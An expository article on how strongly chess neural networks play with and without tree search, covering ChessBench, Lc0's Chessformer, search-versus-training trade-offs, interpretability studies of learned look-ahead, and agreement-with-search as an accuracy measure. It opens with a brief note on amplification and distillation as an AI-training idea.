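Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has used this loop as a model for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. In a 2017 essay about AlphaGo Zero, he compared the search to a person who splits a hard question into parts and gives them to many copies of an AI assistant. He calls this process amplification, and the combined answer should be better than a single copy's. Distillation, which means training one copy to give that answer directly, then produces a better assistant for the next round. The main objection is that amplification may not work outside games. A chess search calculates with exact rules, and the results of finished games do not depend on the network's estimates. Critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky doubt that difficult judgements can always be split into parts that separate assistants can handle. There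 may also be no final result to expose an error that all the copies share, and training would then carry that error into each new round.

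## How well networks play without search, and what search adds

A chess program can skip search and play the network's top choice. In published tests, doing so lowered playing strength by about 300 to 1,600 Elo points. The size of the drop depends on how much search the comparison allows and on what "without search" means, because a program can turn a network's outputs into a move in several ways.

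### ChessBench and three ways to choose a move

Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how much of Stockfish's search a network can reproduce in its weights. They took 10 million games played on Lichess in February 2023, removed duplicate positions and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in each remaining position. The dataset, ChessBench, contains about 530 million positions and 15.3 billion move values. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed 24 years to compute these values. The researchers then trained transformers with 9, 136 and 270 million weights on them.

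Such a network can choose a move in three ways. In the position with the check on b4, they work as follows:

- Predict each move's value. The network receives the position together with one move, say knight to c3, and estimates the win percentage Stockfish would give that move. The program repeats this for all four moves and plays the one with the highest estimate.
- Predict the value of each resulting position. The program makes each move on its internal board and runs the network on the new position. Since it is then Black's turn, the program picks the move that leaves Black with the lowest value.
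- Name the best move. The network outputs a policy trained only on Stockfish's choices, and the program plays the top choice.

Ruoss and colleagues compared the three methods using networks with 9 million weights. The Elo figures below are relative to the network that names the best move:

| What the network predicts | Matches Stockfish's move | Puzzles solved | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
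|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 63.0% | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each resulting position | 58.5% | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

The first three columns of results come from training on the same million games. Those games contain about 55 million positions but 1.6 billion legal moves, so the network that predicts move values had about 29 times as many examples as the other two. Ruoss and colleagues suspected this explained its lead. When they gave each network 40 million examples, the two value methods were practically equal.

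The network that predicts the best move was still about 250 points behind. Ruoss and colleagues think this is because its training target leaves out Stockfish's evaluations of the other moves. A position with two nearly equal moves and a position where every alternative loses the queen both get a 1 for one move and a 0 for the rest. They suspect that training on a probability for every move would close most of the gap, but they did not test this. The value methods may also benefit from extra computation, since they run the network about thirty times per decision, while the best-move network runs once.

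The networks in the main results were trained on move values from all 10 million games. The largest solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles start from a position in the training data, so the network can't have memorised most of the answers.

### One network with and without search

The same study measured what search adds to a given network. Ruoss and colleagues ran AlphaZero and Lc0 in three ways each and entered all of them in a tournament with 400 games per pair:

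| How the program chooses | AlphaZero, Elo | AlphaZero, puzzles | Lc0, Elo | Lc0, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's top choice | 1777 | 56.1% | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Best value after one move | 1992 | 82.0% | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Search with 400 visits | 2470 | 95.6% | 2858 | 99.6% |

Searching 400 visits added 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's strength and 566 to Lc0's, compared with playing the policy's top move. By the Elo formula, Lc0's policy alone would score about 4% against Lc0 with that search. But a better network can make up for some missing search. Lc0's policy alone was 300 points stronger than AlphaZero choosing moves by value, and only 178 points weaker than AlphaZero with 400 visits.

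DeepMind's largest transformer had a rating of 2299 in this tournament, level with Lc0's policy, although it solved clearly more puzzles.

The stated margins of error are 15 to 25 points, but the true uncertainty is probably larger. In an earlier version of the same study, quoted by Monroe and Chalmers, the ratings for AlphaZero's policy and value were 1620 and 1853, about 150 points below the later figures. The largest transformer's rating was 2299 in both versions.

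### Why one network has ratings of 2895 and 2299

The transformer with 270 million weights reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in 174 games against people, and 2299 in 228 games that were almost all against other programs. These ratings can't be on a single scale, because they belong to the same network and a gap of 596 points would give the higher-rated player an expected score of 97% against the lower-rated one. Ruoss and colleagues then set the scale of their own tournament to give this network a rating of 2299, so the tournament doesn't independently confirm that figure.

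One possible reason for the gap is that people and programs on Lichess rarely play each other, so the ratings of the two groups can drift apart.

Another is that people resign lost positions while programs play on, which matters because this network has trouble finishing won games. Every forced mate counts as 100% in its training data, so it may switch from one winning plan to another until it makes a mistake. To limit this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish pick among the network's five best moves whenever the network and Stockfish both scored all five above 99%, so the player had some help from search in those positions.

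Programs may also punish tactical errors more reliably. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that most losses to programs resulted from a single tactical blunder. In one game, the network took a pawn on h3 with its bishop and lost the bishop after a pawn advanced to g4. A search of a few half-moves would normally catch such a mistake. The published results do not show how much each of these three causes contributes.

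Ruoss and colleagues call an online blitz rating of 2895 grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master" because online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks at classical time limits. Apart from online blitz, the only recorded games against a person that they know of are from a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100.

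Changing the opponents can even change the order of the networks. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper about a chess transformer that follows written instructions on playing style, rated DeepMind's three networks from games against Stockfish alone. The network with 136 million weights was rated 2584, higher than the one with 270 million at 2505, and the smallest was rated 2403. In direct games, two of the paper's own networks, rated about 1900 on the same scale, beat two opponents rated about 100 points higher. Ratings based on a single opponent therefore seem to predict results against others poorly.

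### Choosing by value is a search one move deep

Choosing by value takes one run of the network for every legal move, while playing the policy's top choice takes a single run.

Monroe and Chalmers describe choosing a move by value as emulating a search of depth 1, which is minimax one half-move deep. DeepMind's main networks are a borderline case because they receive the move as an input and never the position after it, but they still need one run per legal move. So "searchless" can describe programs whose computation per move differs by a factor of twenty or thirty.

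The additional runs bring a fairly small gain. They added 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Lc0 in the tournament above, and only 38 for the transformer that Monroe and Chalmers tested in 2024. A tree search can make better use of the same computation, because it uses the priors to avoid hopeless moves and can examine the opponent's replies. Braun's network gained roughly 700 points from a search of 64 visits, although on a different rating scale.

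In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, Lc0 took 4 milliseconds to play its policy's top choice and 117 milliseconds to choose a move by value. A search with 400 visits took 116 milliseconds and was 440 Elo points stronger than choosing by value. Choosing by value was slow because the program evaluated the positions after each legal move one at a time, whereas Lc0's search evaluates positions in batches.

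### Chessformer

The strongest published results without search come from Lc0's recent transformers, which their developers call Chessformers. Monroe and colleagues tested one with 191 million weights in a tournament modelled on DeepMind's, and fixed the rating of DeepMind's largest network at 2299 again:

| Network and method | Elo | Puzzles solved | Arithmetic operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
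| Chessformer, policy | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, value | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Older Lc0 network, policy | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Older Lc0 network, value | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 billion |
| DeepMind's largest, move values | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |

The margins of error are 36 to 40 points. The operation counts for the value methods are based on a cautious estimate of 20 legal moves per position.

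With a single run per move, the Chessformer was 75 points ahead of DeepMind's network and used about 1/56 of the computation. A policy can therefore play well on its own, even though naming the best move was the weakest method in DeepMind's comparison. One likely reason is that the Chessformer learned to predict visit shares, which contain information about several moves in each position.

The Chessformer's design also suits chess better. DeepMind's transformer receives the board as a line of characters, in which opposite corners are as far apart as possible even though a bishop can move between them in a single turn. The Chessformer has a component that learns which squares are related and adjusts those relations to the position. In a test with small networks, this component added 83 Elo points compared with the simplest way of encoding the squares and raised agreement with the search.

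The improvement carries over to the full engine. Monroe and colleagues tested Lc0 with the Chessformer against Lc0 with the older convolutional network, which is about the same size, in 2,000 games at each of three time limits. The Chessformer version was ahead by 112, 111 and 105 rating points. By comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17.

Without search, the same two networks were 278 points apart. This gap can't be compared directly with the full-engine gap, because the full-engine games started from openings that favour one side, but search probably corrects some of the weaker network's mistakes. Quadrupling the thinking time made no clear difference to the lead, though these games were very fast, with a starting allowance of roughly 8 to 32 seconds each.

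Lc0 with Chessformer networks has also won tournaments ahead of Stockfish. It beat Stockfish in the final of TCEC Cup 11, a knockout event with 32 engines, and finished first in TCEC Swiss 6 and 7, which each had around 40 engines. The top engines play fewer games against each other in these events than in the main TCEC championship, which Stockfish kept winning.

Miłosz and colleagues tested whether training a Chessformer for play without search would make it play better that way. The network had been trained to predict how a search divides its visits among moves, which is not quite the same as predicting the best move for a player that can't search. Its training positions also came from games played with search, so they may differ from those it reaches without search. They therefore continued the training with games in which the network played itself without search. After about 2,000 training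 steps, its score on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, but its playing strength improved only slightly, if at all. At least in such a short run, this training did little to close the gap to an engine that searches.

### Strength and the search budget

Braun's small network shows how strength grows as the same network searches more:

| Visits per move | Elo | Gain over the previous row |
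|---|---|---|
| None (policy's top choice) | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The gains shrink, but even the last step adds 137 points, which gives the longer search an expected score of 0.69 against the shorter one.

Each rating comes from only 100 games against one opponent. Braun also tested every budget against a second opponent, and the rating for 100 visits was only 2,328 in those games, so the size of the early gains is uncertain. The two largest searches evaluated 4 and 16 positions at once, which may account for part of the slowdown.

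The gain from search varies between networks. According to *CHSM8*, a transformer called ChessLFM improves from 1687 to 2001 with its own search, which takes about 30 times as long per move. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that programs in the AlphaGo line gained more from extra thinking time than conventional engines did.

Searching longer doesn't help if the evaluation is wrong in every position the search can reach. Monroe and Chalmers give an example from a game in which Lc0 built a fortress against Stockfish. Without searching, their network gave the only drawing move, king to g7, a policy of 0.93 and put the probability of a draw at 0.76. Stockfish searched 11 billion nodes and still scored the position as a seven-pawn advantage for itself. Its score stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves, and the game ended in a draw. Monroe and Chalmers chose this position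 to illustrate a strength of their network, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

### Trading training against search

A program can reach a given strength with a well-trained network and a short search, or with a weaker network and a longer one. Jones (2021) measured this trade-off by training AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex on small boards. At the same strength, each tenfold increase in training computation reduced the search computation needed by a factor of about fifteen, until the search was down to a single node.

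Suppose a program needs 1,500 units of search computation per move to play at a certain level, but would need only 100 after ten times as much training. Training happens once, while search runs on every move, so whether the extra training saves computation overall depends on how much the program will play. Let T be the computation used for the original training, and U the computation the original program would use for search in all its future games. The original program uses T + U in total, and the better-trained one uses 10T + U/15. The extra training therefore reduces total computation if U is more than about 9.6 times T.

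Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, studied the effect of training in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each placement. If two programs have training budgets C₁ and C₂, each with the best network size for its budget, the first one's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + (C₂/C₁)^α).

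Neumann and Gros found α = 0.55 in both Connect Four and Pentago. By their calculation, Jones's results for Hex correspond to an α of about 1.3. A program with ten times the training computation of its opponent would have an expected score of 0.78 in Connect Four or Pentago (a lead of 220 Elo points) and 0.95 in Hex (520 points). Neumann and Gros do not know why the games differ so much. One possibility is that Jones made the larger networks both deeper and wider, while they only made theirs wider.

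The best network size also grew about fourfold for every tenfold increase in training computation. These trends ended when the programs approached perfect play, which is within reach in Connect Four but not in chess.

The only comparison for chess is rough. Braun trained a network with 470,000 weights, about a thirteenth as many as the original network, on positions from the main run. With 100,000 visits per move, it reached a rating of 2,873, slightly below the original network's rating with 1,000 visits. The small network needed more than 100 times as many visits for the same strength. If the computation per visit were proportional to the number of weights, the small network would have used at least seven times as much computation in total. Braun found that speed does not follow size that closely, so the real factor could be quite different.

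Language models can similarly make up for less training by producing more output. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI safety organisation MIRI, compares two groups of models on difficult science questions. Models with a tenth of the training computation needed 14 times as many tokens of output to reach the same score as the others (1.6 million compared with about 111,000). According to the page, this works only up to a certain point.

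### Unusual positions

A network playing without search relies on positions being similar to those in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting order of the back-rank pieces. The network's Lichess rating against other programs was 2054 in ordinary chess but 1539 in Chess960.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested this in more detail. They trained a network with 270 million weights to name Stockfish's best move, using ChessBench without the positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens. They did not remove illegal moves from its output, so the test also shows how well the network had learned the rules:

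| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles that require an earlier promotion | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial positions with up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

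The network followed the rules well even in positions unlike any in its training data. It made only four illegal moves in the unusual puzzles, each time moving a pinned piece and exposing its own king. A program with a search can't make this error, because it generates its moves from the rules.

Move quality dropped much more than legality. The Chess960 figure overstates the drop, because many first moves are about equally good and the network can pick one of them without matching Stockfish. Complete games are a better test. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments with five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960.

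They also tried Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network came last against versions of Fairy-Stockfish, a program for chess variants, but won 107 of its 500 games. It did better as Black, with 76 wins, even though it had never been trained to win by capturing every enemy piece.

Neither study tested the same network with search, so it is unclear how much of the lost strength search would recover. The weakened versions of Stockfish handled the change to Chess960 better, which fits the idea that calculating continuations depends less on familiar positions.

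Against the public on Lichess, the network earned a higher rating than 48.5% of players in ordinary chess, 42.9% in Chess960 and 8.4% in Horde. The drop in Chess960 was small against these opponents, most likely because people also rely on familiar openings. Stockfish, by contrast, searches the same way from any starting position.

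## How the network arrives at its move

A strong policy could come from recognising patterns, just as someone who has seen thousands of attacks on a castled king may suggest a bishop sacrifice on h7 without calculating anything. But the network could also work out some continuations internally in a single run, doing a little of what a tree search does. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by playing strength, so they have examined the numbers inside the networks.

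Chess networks certainly contain knowledge of the first kind. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which McGrath and colleagues found familiar concepts in AlphaZero's network, such as the advantage of having both bishops. Whether networks also calculate is harder to establish, and the question involves three separate claims:

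- The network represents future moves, so that one can read them from its internal numbers.
- These representations affect the output, so that changing them changes the policy.
- The network compares alternative lines and prefers a move because its line turns out better.

Only the third would amount to a search inside the network.

### The squares of future moves

Most of the studies below use the same Lc0 transformer, which has 109 million parameters and 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. It keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and each layer updates these vectors in two steps. First, 24 attention heads carry information between squares. Each head assigns each of the 4,096 pairs of squares a weight that determines how much information passes from one to the other. A feed-forward part then recalculates each square's vector separately. After the last layer, the network scores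 each move using the vectors of its origin and destination squares.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, guessed that information about future moves would also be stored on the squares those moves involve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions have at least three half-moves: the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. They discarded puzzles that a smaller Lc0 network could solve, since simple patterns might be enough to solve them, and puzzles the main network got wrong, because they would not have known which wrong line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

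This selection makes look-ahead easier to find, but the results provide little evidence about quiet positions. The selection also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed.

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to find out which squares matter. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that greatly altered the main network's policy but hardly affected the smaller network's. They then ran the main network on the original position, replacing one square's vector at one layer with that square's vector from the altered position. If the solution's probability dropped, the square held information the network was using at that layer.

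They measured the drop in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the destination of the first move mattered most in the last layers, as one would expect. In between, the destination of the follow-up move also had a large effect. Replacing its vector at layer 10 lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than these three, the most influential averaged only 0.55. In the example, the follow-up's destination is h4, which the rook reaches only on White's next turn.

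Patching supports the claim that information on this square affects the output, but it doesn't reveal what the information is.

### From the follow-up back to the first move

The information on h4 can influence the choice of the knight move only if it reaches g6, where the knight lands. When Jenner and colleagues patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time, one head in layer 12 had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, this head's largest attention weight carried information from the follow-up move's destination to the first move's destination.

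They then set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the solution's log-odds fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, zeroing the single weight lowered the log-odds by less than 1.5, so that weight can't be the only route.

Other heads seem to compute the follow-up's consequences. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads whose weights resemble knight moves, 27 that resemble bishop moves and 29 that resemble rook moves. If the follow-up was a rook move, they blocked the information leaving its destination square in the rook heads, but left the connection for the move itself intact. This lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect.

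The last test used a probe, a small formula trained to read one fact from the network's internal numbers. Given the destination of the first move, the probe compared that square's vector with every other square's and picked the most likely destination of the follow-up move. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12. A probe trained on a network with random weights was right only 15% of the time, so the probe wasn't working out the answer by itself.

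A probe can show that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Together, the probe and patching results are good evidence for the first two claims in these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not test the third, and they call their finding look-ahead rather than search.

### The case against calling it search

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post by the LessWrong user p.b., argues that all this evidence also fits pattern recognition, since a pattern can span several moves. For example, a network that has learned a certain mating attack must detect whether a rook can reach h4, so h4 will affect its output even if it never calculates a line. Unfamiliar positions would help distinguish the two explanations, because a general search procedure should still work there but stored patterns should not.

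The post therefore tests the network on composed chess problems, which rarely resemble positions from games. In 1,895 problems with only one winning move, the network's top choice was right slightly more than half the time. It did better on longer mates than on shorter ones, the opposite of what one would expect if it calculated the mate. Its value estimate averaged about a 40% chance of winning in the problems it solved, however long the mate, and about 30% in those it missed, whereas a player who had found a forced mate would be almost certain of winning.

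The argument from the value is weaker than it looks, because the value reflects all the moves the policy might play, not just its top choice. Suppose the policy gives a 50% probability to a move after which the network expects to win 90% of the time, and the rest to moves that never win. The expected win rate is then 45%, even though the top choice is correct. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on puzzles selected the same way as Jenner's. For the solved puzzles, they averaged the values after every legal move, weighted by the policy, and got a win probability of 70.4%, compared with the network's direct estimate of 63.0%.

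The depth comparison also depends on the test set. On ordinary Lichess puzzles, a larger Lc0 network without search finds 99.6% of mates in one, 89.0% of mates in three and 70.7% of mates in five. Composers may hide the first move better in short mates than in long ones, as the post suggests. The decline on ordinary puzzles doesn't prove that the network calculates, since long mates probably match fewer familiar patterns.

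According to the post, its results would also fit a mixture, in which the network relies mostly on patterns and look-ahead occasionally helps. This is compatible with everything Jenner and colleagues found. They chose puzzles that require look-ahead, and they make no claim about how much it contributes to the network's overall strength.

### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the player's third and fourth moves. The effects were weaker for later moves. For the fourth move, six half-moves after the first, patching had only a small effect, and a probe did only slightly better than on a random network.

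The effects were strongest when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player continued on another square. They were weakest when the player recaptured on the square the opponent had just moved to. This order mostly held whether the sequence came at the start of the line or later. The head in layer 12 also carried information from the third and fourth moves. It mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in other lines. The network seems to have a set of reusable mechanisms, each for a certain type of tactic, which is more general than memorised positions but much narrower than a search that can follow any legal move.

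Cruz's probes could read the opponent's replies with high accuracy, but patching the squares of those replies had no strong direct effect, so representation and effect need separate tests. The replies may influence the policy by a route that patching misses, or the network may represent them without using them much.

Cruz also looked for signs that the network compares lines. This required puzzles with two first moves that each had a probability of at least 0.30 and a clear continuation. The two lines also had to use different squares. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles qualified. Patching the square of the follow-up move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other.

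Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers both lines. It suggests that each line's follow-up supports its own first move. But the probabilities sum to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the probabilities of the others. The result would therefore be the same if the network scored each move separately and only the softmax compared them. In puzzles where both lines fit the pattern that the layer-12 head responds to, the head also seemed to handle each line independently. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

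### The policy at each layer

Sandmann and colleagues approached the question differently and asked which move the network would choose if it stopped early. They switched off everything that the later layers would add and passed the unfinished vectors to the policy output. They did this after each layer, and let the resulting policies play a tournament:

| Policy read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
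| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

Half of the gain from input to output comes in the last two layers. On average, the early policies' probabilities are about as concentrated as the final policy's, but they rank the moves in a very different order until about layer 12.

In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight with check on g3. The knight move is the top choice after layer 6, with 27%. After layer 9, a queen check that loses the queen leads with 49%, and after layer 12 a rook move leads with 52%. The knight move returns to first place after layer 13 and ends with 88%.

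Such a sequence may not accurately show how the network arrives at its move, because the policy output was trained only on the final layer's vectors. An earlier layer may hold useful information in a form that this output can't use. A rating of 1082 after layer 10 therefore measures what the policy output can extract at that point, which may be less than the layer contains.

### Solutions that disappear

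In many puzzles, the solution is the network's top choice at some layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". They collected 8,648 for this network, using filters like Jenner's, and also found some in several other Lc0 networks. Of the 8,648, 87.3% have a solution that involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network's final choice is a quiet move.

The earlier layers favour aggressive moves, so they may have found the sacrifices by chance, without any look-ahead. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on these puzzles and found similar patterns. A probe identified the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and that move's square again had an unusually large effect on the solution's probability.

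The most direct test used 2,068 puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the solution was still the top choice after layer 13. Cutting the single connection in the layer-12 head removed the solution from first place in 29.9% of them, while cutting all of that head's other connections did so in only 9.8%. Look-ahead thus contributed to many of the solutions that later disappeared. The others may have relied on different connections or on no look-ahead.

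The network often loses the solution at the very end. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution still ranks first after the last layer's attention heads, and only the final feed-forward part changes the choice.

### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers prefer safe moves. To measure this, they used the handwritten evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an old version without a neural network. For a term such as king safety, they calculated

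Σ p(m) × (term after m − term before m),

which is the average change in the term if one draws a move from the policy. Compared with earlier layers, the late layers gave more weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less to creating threats.

The correlation doesn't show that the preference causes the lost solutions, so the researchers tested for causation by changing the network's vectors. Using positions from engine games, they calculated which change to the vectors would make the final policy put more weight on reducing the opponent's threats. They then shifted all 64 vectors in the opposite direction after layer 13.

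On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this shift led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had missed before and miss 129 it had solved, which raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the 8,595 forgotten puzzles that were not in the general set. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

The experiment supports the idea that a preference for safety suppresses many solutions. But steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than restore lost solutions. It makes the policy more aggressive, which suits puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices and other forcing moves. Sandmann and colleagues also don't have a precise account of how the network implements the preference.

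The last layer's changes usually improve the network's choice of move. Without them, the network is about 600 Elo points weaker and finds the first move in only 76.7% of the puzzles that the full network solves.

### What the training search would have chosen

The network was trained to predict the search's visits, not to solve puzzles. Measured by its training loss, the final policy was worse than the policy after layer 13 in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of the solved ones. The training search gave the solutions to the forgotten puzzles 93.1% of its visits on average, while the final policy gave them a median probability of only 0.16, down from 0.26 after layer 13.

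If these positions had come up in training, the target would therefore have been the solution, but they probably never did. The network learned from other positions, and if most sacrifices that look similar fail, giving all of them a low probability keeps the average loss low. This explanation fits the results, but a direct test would have to add such positions to the training data.

The search finds the solutions because it can evaluate the position one move later. In this training run, the search treated unvisited moves at the root as certain wins, so it visited every legal move at least once, however low its prior. In the puzzle positions, the network gives an average win probability of 21.6% and considers a loss more likely than a win. After the solution move, the average win probability rises to 75.6%. So the network has often ranked the winning move first at some layer even when its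 value estimate doesn't indicate that the position is won.

This is how many of the solutions the engine found at normal playing settings, with its priors taken from the final layer or from layer 13:

| Nodes | Forgotten puzzles solved, final policy | Forgotten puzzles solved, policy after layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
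| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The first row follows from the puzzle selection, since with one node the engine plays the policy's top choice. On the solved puzzles, the version with layer 13's priors scores 76.7% with one node and 98.6% with eight. Search quickly corrects most of either policy's errors in puzzles like these.

### Tracing a move through a larger network

The methods so far test squares, heads or whole layers. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the calculation in more detail. They studied BT4, the larger Lc0 network that Miłosz and colleagues later trained to play without search.

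Lin and colleagues approximated each attention and feed-forward part with 16,384 simpler units, called features, of which only 30 are active on a square at any time. Many features have a recognisable meaning. For example, one is active on squares with an enemy knight, and another on squares that an enemy rook defends along a rank. To trace a move, they removed features one at a time and recorded how each removal changed the move's probability and the activity of later features.

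Their main example is a position in which White can checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture on g7. The mate works because a bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7 and the black rook does not defend that square. The features reflect both facts. When Lin and colleagues copied the rook-defence feature to h7, as if the rook defended it, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%.

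The obstacle is White's own pawn on g2, even though it has nothing to do with the mate. Removing the feature that registers this pawn raised the mating move's probability to 90.6%, about the same as removing the pawn from the board. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 overvalues defense here. That resembles the smaller network's preference for safety, but the evidence comes from a single position, and BT4 rarely misses a mate in one.

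They also traced a mate with the same moves as in Jenner's example, a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook move to h4. Features for a rook attack were active on h4, and later features carried this information to g6. This extends the earlier evidence of look-ahead to a second network, though again in only one position.

The features approximate the original output, and in some layers they may miss up to 40% of its variation. People also have to interpret what each feature means. Removing a feature shows that it matters but doesn't confirm their interpretation.

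Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the two most probable moves in a position. The two moves shared only about 13 of these features on average, and about 3 when the network gave one move a much higher probability. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move. They call this parallel reasoning. It suggests that BT4 scores different moves largely separately, before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A tree search, by contrast, uses the results from one line to decide which line to examine next, and no mechanism of that kind has been found inside the network in these experiments.

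## Agreement with search as a measure of the network's accuracy

Outside the endgames that tablebases cover, nobody can look up whether a network's top choice is right, so developers usually compare it with the move that search chooses. The share of positions in which the two match is the agreement rate, which papers often report as "policy accuracy". The name is misleading because a wrong move counts as accurate if search chose it too.

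### The agreement rate

For n test positions, let a(x) be the network's top choice in position x and b(x) the search choice. The agreement rate is

g = (number of positions in which a(x) = b(x)) / n.

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *Derived metrics for the game of Go*, call this the hit rate. They measured it for four versions of KataGo's network: an early and a final version of a smaller network with 20 blocks of layers, and the same for a larger one with 40. The test positions came from four Go games:

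| Game | 20 blocks, early | 20 blocks, final | 40 blocks, early | 40 blocks, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historic game, 1846 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | 55.7% | 55.7% | 56.6% | 58.0% |
| Japanese title match, 2019 | 53.2% | 58.4% | 53.7% | 61.0% |
| Amateur game, 2020 | 58.5% | 57.4% | 63.8% | 61.2% |
| All four games | 57.5% | 58.8% | 58.6% | 61.4% |

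Overall, the strongest network agrees with its search most often, but in the amateur game both final versions agree less than the early ones. This difference may be due to chance. A game of 200 positions gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and the real margin is larger because positions from the same game resemble each other. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 9,200 independent positions.

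The rate also depends on the choice of positions, the search budget and the treatment of ties, so a report should state all three, as well as which network guided the search. A network can be compared with its own search (as in the Go example), another network's search, or a different engine (Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish).

### From agreement to accuracy

To read an agreement rate as the network's accuracy, one has to accept three premises:

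1. The search is right much more often than the network, and ideally almost always.
2. When the search is wrong, the network does not make the same mistake.
3. The test positions are representative of the positions one cares about.

Suppose for now that every position has exactly one best move. Let y be the share of positions in which network and search choose the same wrong move, and r the share in which the network is right and the search is wrong. Then

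accuracy = g − y + r.

Suppose the network's top choice matches the search's move in 630 of 1,000 positions, but both are wrong in 40 of those. In another 10 positions, the search rejects a correct top choice. The network is then right in 630 − 40 + 10 = 600 positions, so its accuracy is 60%, and the 63% agreement rate overstates it.

It is doubtful that a network and its own search make independent errors, because the search takes its priors and values from the network. If the network gives a refutation almost no probability, or overrates a fortress, the search may make the same error. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes how comparison with an imperfect reference usually understates accuracy if the two sets of errors are independent, but can overstate it if they are strongly correlated.

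Machine-learning researchers also use agreement to estimate accuracy when they don't have the correct answers. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) compares a classifier with a group of other models, and its formula for the error of the estimate includes the covariance between their mistakes. This covariance is unknown because calculating it requires the correct answers, and y and r are unknown in chess for the same reason.

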